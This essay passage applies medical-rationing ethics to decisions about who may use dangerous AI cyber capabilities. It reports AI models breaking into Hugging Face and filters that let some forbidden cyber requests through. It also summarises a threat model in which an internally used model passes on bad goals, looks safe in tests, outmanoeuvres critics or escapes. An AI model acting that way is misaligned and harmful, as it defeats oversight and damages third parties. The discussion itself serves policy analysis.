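Oregon's troubles suggest that people won't soon agree on what makes one patient's claim stronger than another's. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin therefore asked in the late 1990s what would make a refusal acceptable to people who disagree with it. They called their answer accountability for reasonableness. It has four conditions:

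- **Publicity.** The decision and the reasons for it are open to everyone it affects.
- **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet patients' needs with limited resources. "The drug adds two weeks of life" qualifies, and "he is active in his church" doesn't.
- **Revision and appeal.** People can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers change it if new evidence or arguments call for it.
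- **Enforcement.** Somebody, whether a regulator or the profession itself, makes sure that the other three conditions are met.

A committee could meet Daniels and Sabin's conditions while judging each patient individually, if it published its reasons and heard appeals. Using a formula might not be enough to meet them if its designers refused to explain the weights. In the terms of the *British Medical Journal* debate, Daniels and Sabin agree with Doyal on openness and leave room for Mechanic's flexibility.

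| | Publicity | Relevance | Revision and appeal | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle committee | Secret meetings and anonymous members | Mixed: medical fitness, but also income and church work | No procedure; one man succeeded by turning up | None |
| Oregon | Public list and hearings | Disputed until the state changed its survey | Regular revision of the list | Federal approval |
| NICE | Published guidance and reasons, with some prices confidential | Cost and benefit, with extra weight for severity | Companies and patient groups can appeal | Courts, and a duty on the health service to fund approved treatments |
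| American liver score | Published formula | Urgency | Revised in 2023; doctors can request exceptions | Weak when officials skip the list |

When NICE restricted the use of a drug for Alzheimer's disease, it gave the companies that sold it a read-only copy of its economic model. They could see the results but couldn't test them by changing the assumptions. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that this was unfair and that the companies should have a working version. By that standard, publishing a conclusion with its reasons isn't always enough for someone who wants to challenge it.

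The second condition matters most and is the vaguest. By most accounts, the Seattle committee's members were fair-minded, and they thought church work was relevant because it suggested that a man could stick to a hard treatment. Somebody has to decide whose sense of relevance counts. Two honest committees could also meet all four conditions and reach opposite decisions about the same drug. Daniels and Sabin accept this because they are describing what makes a decision legitimate, and a legitimate decision can still be wrong.

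The conditions also have to hold at every level of rationing. *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge*, which applies them to intensive care, points out that governments ration through budgets and hospitals through the equipment they buy, before any doctor chooses between patients. A hospital can publish a careful rule for who gets its last bed without explaining why it has only ten beds.

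Norway has gone further than most countries in writing down its criteria, and *Rationing cancer treatment* reports interviews about how people in the clinic see this approach. The participants all endorsed explicit priorities, and one cancer doctor said he couldn't selfishly demand a drug that cost two million kroner per year of life gained. But they didn't trust the central process that applied the criteria, and they worried about the patient in front of them.

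## How access to an AI capability differs from a scarce treatment

The Seattle committee had two dialysis places and five candidates, so it had to turn three people away whatever criteria it used. A company with five applicants for Plover, the invented AI model, could admit all of them, because one customer's use of a model doesn't normally take anything from another. If the company refuses an applicant, it's because they might harm people who never applied.

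### A threshold without a queue

In medicine, supply usually sets the cut-off. When a hospital buys another machine, the next patient on the list gets treatment, though he is no more ill than before. The cut-off for a model can depend on harm alone. Suppose access to Plover is worth $200,000 a year to a power company, and a thief who took over its account would do $100 million of damage. Admitting the power company is worthwhile if the yearly chance of such a theft is below

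200,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.2%,

however many others have applied.

Places become scarce again if the company also limits the total risk. Suppose it accepts a 10% chance a year of one such theft, and each organisation it admits adds 0.1%. It can then admit about 100, and the 101st is refused because others have taken the places, much as a patient in Seattle was. But the company can make more places by improving its safeguards. If better account security halves the risk from each organisation, it can admit about 200.

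### Trust instead of need

Doctors allocating a scarce treatment rank patients by need and likely benefit, and blood tests can show fairly well how close a liver patient is to death. A developer deciding who gets access to an AI capability has to predict what applicants will do with it, and the dangerous ones have a strong incentive to lie.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for Plover and ten of them are criminals. The company's checks catch nine of the ten, but also wrongly reject 5% of the honest applicants, or about 500 people. More than 98% of the people it refuses meant no harm, so it needs a decent way to reconsider refusals.

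A capability threshold can't sort users, because Plover is equally capable whoever uses it. The company needs a second rule for deciding who gets access. That rule will probably depend on signs of trustworthiness such as certificates and business registrations, which an established firm has but a gifted student may lack. The Seattle committee treated church work as a sign of character, which similarly favoured people like its own members.

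### Access in parts, and for a limited time

A patient either got a place on dialysis or didn't, and taking it back would have killed them. An AI developer, by contrast, can give some users access to part of a model's ability, watch what they do with it and switch it off. The developer can therefore attach a threshold to one ability instead of the whole model, and set that threshold fairly low, because it can correct a mistake.

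Mistakes can still do harm before they are corrected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help, was refused, and used an open Chinese model instead. Filters also miss some requests they should block. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and complied with the rest.

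A threshold for publishing weights has to be right the first time, which is a good reason to make it stricter than the threshold for a hosted service.

Even a well-enforced restriction becomes less effective as rivals catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index of general capability. The gap may be longer for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that in October the best open model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Such comparisons mostly exclude models that outsiders can't test, so open models are probably further behind what developers use internally.

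A restriction on Plover should therefore have a review date, and its value depends on what defenders do before then. Anthropic gave partners early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. In its June 2026 announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. If programmers could repair 1,000 a month, a six-month lead would leave more than 4,000 unrepaired.

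Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that users hadn't yet received to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### The developer keeps what it withholds

Unlike a hospital that refuses a patient a drug, a developer that withholds a model can keep using it itself, including to build the next one. If Plover makes research 50% faster and the company keeps it internal for six months, the company does nine months' work in that time while its rivals do six.

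*Beware delaying public deployment*, a note from AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, builds a more general argument on this. It was a response to the restrictions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A developer uses an advanced model internally to automate AI research, and the model helps to build its successor.
2. If that model has bad goals, or serves only a few people, it can pass them on to the successor.
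3. By the time the company considers releasing a successor powerful enough to seize control, stopping it is probably too late. The AI may look safe in tests, outmanoeuvre its critics or escape, and competitors may push the company to release it anyway.
4. Delaying public release therefore leaves the most important stage untouched. It also widens the gap between what insiders have and what everyone else can see.

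The wider gap concentrates power, because a few people have abilities that others lack. It also hides risk, since outside researchers can't study the model and politicians may not believe it exists. According to the note, giving access to a few chosen partners misses most of the benefits of public release. The note tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. If a model is close to automating AI research, the note even favors releasing it publicly before the company uses it for that research.

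The Hugging Face break-in supports part of this, because keeping a model from customers didn't protect Hugging Face from it. According to Forlini, an unreleased model played a key role in the attack, and OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week later.

On 24 November 2026, it emerged that Anthropic and OpenAI were both debating what to do about future frontier models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, who told Axios that the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and struggled to make them safe enough for release. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Business Today adds that one option was limited access through products for business, science and mathematics.

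The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how widely employees share these views. But in its reply, Anthropic accepted the central point of the AI Futures note: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility started in training and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first, and IBTimes UK quotes Representative Greg Casar as saying the public should hear from them directly.

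The AI Futures note argues for early release but also raises several good objections to it, including the risk of misuse. It concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, though it considers the effect over a few years unclear. It still favors having released Mythos soon after training, on the grounds that the model posed a low risk of global catastrophe. This seems the weakest part of its case, because preventing a wave of computer break-ins at hospitals and banks would be worth several months' delay, even though such a wave would fall well short of a global catastrophe.

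Another reply is that public release speeds up everyone's research, because rivals can use the model for their own work or train on its answers. This shortens the time available for safety work and reduces the lead of a developer that might be more careful. The note calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of early release. Internal use can also help a company find a model's faults before outsiders do.

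The argument is strongest against a company that delays a model's release but keeps using the model itself. Anthropic's delays in November also restricted its own staff. The argument implies that published thresholds should cover internal use. California's law requires a transparency report before a developer publicly deploys a frontier model, so keeping a model internal also postpones that report. A threshold that applies only at release similarly gives developers a reason to keep models secret.

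### Where places really are scarce

Rationing comes back when computing power runs short, because a chip that is running Plover for a bank can't run it for a water company at the same time. In the June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

Anthropic's support for defenders shows how quickly a fixed supply can thin out. On its page for Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company commits up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, at a price of $125 per million output tokens. It later said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best cyber tools. If it divided the credits equally:

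| Recipients | Credits each | Output tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 50, about the number of initial partners | $2 million | 16 billion |
| 200, after the June expansion | $500,000 | 4 billion |
| 200,000 | $500 | 4 million |

The British AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt at its simulated network attack, so the last row wouldn't get anyone very far. (The table ignores input tokens, which cost less.)

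A head start is also scarce by nature, because if everyone gets the model on the same day, defenders have no lead over attackers. To give defenders a lead, the company has to choose who gets access first.

### How the partners got in

Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners for Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also got access because they build or maintain critical software. This criterion is sensible, but many organisations that didn't get access would also meet it.

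In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. It explained this choice better, saying that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic and, for most of them, could affect more than 100 million people. Partners also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement didn't list. An organisation outside the group couldn't tell whether it had been left out because it was too small, too insecure or unknown to Anthropic.

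Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to the model through their cloud services. They would be on almost anyone's list of companies with critical software, so their selection isn't suspicious. But an AI company choosing between two lesser-known suppliers, one of which is also a good customer, would need published criteria to show that the business relationship hadn't determined its choice.

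OpenAI disclosed less about Astra's first testers. It told reporters that they included the American government and companies in its trusted-access programme, and described the group as people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. According to Forlini, it declined to name them.

The two companies' standing programmes for security professionals are more open. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, has three tiers:

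- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply with a photo ID and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. A testing firm can qualify to be considered with one of several proofs, such as a recent credit for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm without one can instead show a year of business registration, two certified testers and a recent report or reference, along with public information about its services.
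- **Specialized Access** covers tests of systems such as power grids and flight software, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application with the American government.

The alternative route for smaller firms reduces the bias towards established names. Meeting the listed conditions still doesn't guarantee approval, and the free plan doesn't qualify.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks, and OpenAI publishes a table of which models refuse less at each tier. OpenAI said in September that Blue access to Astra would follow the first tests, but in November the model still had its standard safeguards for Blue users. Individuals must be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key. OpenAI also weighs identity and trust, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. OpenAI's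 *Trusted Access for Cyber* listed the same factors in June. Like the Seattle committee's factors, they have no published weights. The form for organisations, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, requires only that applicants submit a complete and accurate application and be willing to answer further questions.

### Two rules to publish

A company needs one rule for when to restrict a capability and another for who may still use it. If it publishes only one of them, outsiders learn very little about the other.

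OpenAI published the first rule for Astra, its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but nobody outside the company could work out who would become an early tester. Anthropic explains in detail how a security firm can qualify for a tier, but its scaling policy has no cyber threshold, so the firm can't predict which future abilities will require that tier.

Daniels and Sabin's four conditions for a fair procedure apply to both rules:

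| Condition | When to restrict a capability | Who may still use it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | OpenAI publishes a cyber threshold; Anthropic explained its Mythos decision afterwards | Detailed for Anthropic's tiers, unweighted factors for Daybreak, general descriptions for the first partners |
| Relevance | Danger, safeguards and unrepaired flaws count; a rival's launch date doesn't | Permission to test, account security and the damage an attack would do count; money spent doesn't |
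| Revision and appeal | Companies revise their own thresholds | Refused applicants go back to the company |
| Enforcement | Mainly the company, with some legal duties | Mainly the company, with American officials in Anthropic's top tier |

Both companies do reasonably well on relevance. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. Their appeals processes are weaker. An applicant whom Anthropic refuses can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence. OpenAI tells people who fail its verification to review the requirements and follow the instructions in their notice. Neither route sends the case to an independent reviewer, who might notice that a company keeps refusing the same kind of honest applicant.

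Decisions about access to an AI capability also affect people who never applied for it. Unlike a rejected patient, a hospital whose records a Plover user might steal has no decision of its own to appeal. It should still be able to argue that a capability needs restricting or that the eligibility criteria are too generous. If only applicants could appeal, appeals would tend to widen access over time.

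### Medicines that are dangerous to others

Prescription-only drugs are a closer comparison than dialysis, because the reason for restricting them is danger. Since 1951, American law has required a prescription for drugs that people can't use safely without a practitioner's supervision. The Food and Drug Administration decides which drugs meet that test, and a doctor separately decides which patients get them. Neither normally sells the drug, whereas an AI company writes and applies the rules for both decisions and earns money from the model.

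Most prescription requirements protect patients from their own mistakes, though limits on antibiotics and opioids also protect other people. A doctor also owes a duty to the patient and usually examines him, whereas a reviewer at an AI company owes the applicant much less and may have seen only his documents. The company has more control in one respect, because it can monitor every request to a hosted model, while a pharmacist can't monitor how patients use their pills.

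Restricted distribution programmes for drugs are a closer comparison still. Thalidomide causes severe birth defects, so it most endangers a child who never agreed to take it. When the American regulator approved the drug in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, it required the manufacturer, Celgene, to control who could prescribe, dispense and take it. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests, and nobody could get more than four weeks' supply at a time. Similar conditions for Plover might include registered users, security checks and access that expires unless the company renews it.

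The programme also shows how a seller can misuse a restriction. In 2014 the generic drug maker Mylan sued Celgene, which had cited safety in refusing to sell it the samples it needed to develop a copy. The companies settled in 2019, and that December Congress gave generic manufacturers a way to sue for samples. An AI developer that runs its own access programme could similarly keep out a rival, or a researcher who might embarrass it, and call the refusal a safety measure. An appeal to an outside body would be most useful in such a case.

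Giving defenders early access to an AI model resembles giving some groups a vaccine first. Vaccinating a nurse can protect her patients, and early access for the maintainer of a widely used program can protect everyone who runs it. In December 2020, when doses were scarce, an American advisory committee put health workers and residents of long-term care homes first. Britain's committee began with care-home residents and staff, followed by people over 80 and front-line health workers. Both committees published their order. Anthropic has named the kinds of organisation it will add next, such as infrastructure providers and open-source maintainers, but has not given an order or dates.

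By 19 April 2021 every American adult was eligible for a vaccine, because supply had grown. Plover's company couldn't expand access just by increasing supply, because the wrong person might use the model to break into a hospital's computers, whereas a vaccine given to the wrong person only wastes a dose. The company would have to vet each group before letting it in, and could open access to the next group once enough flaws had been repaired.
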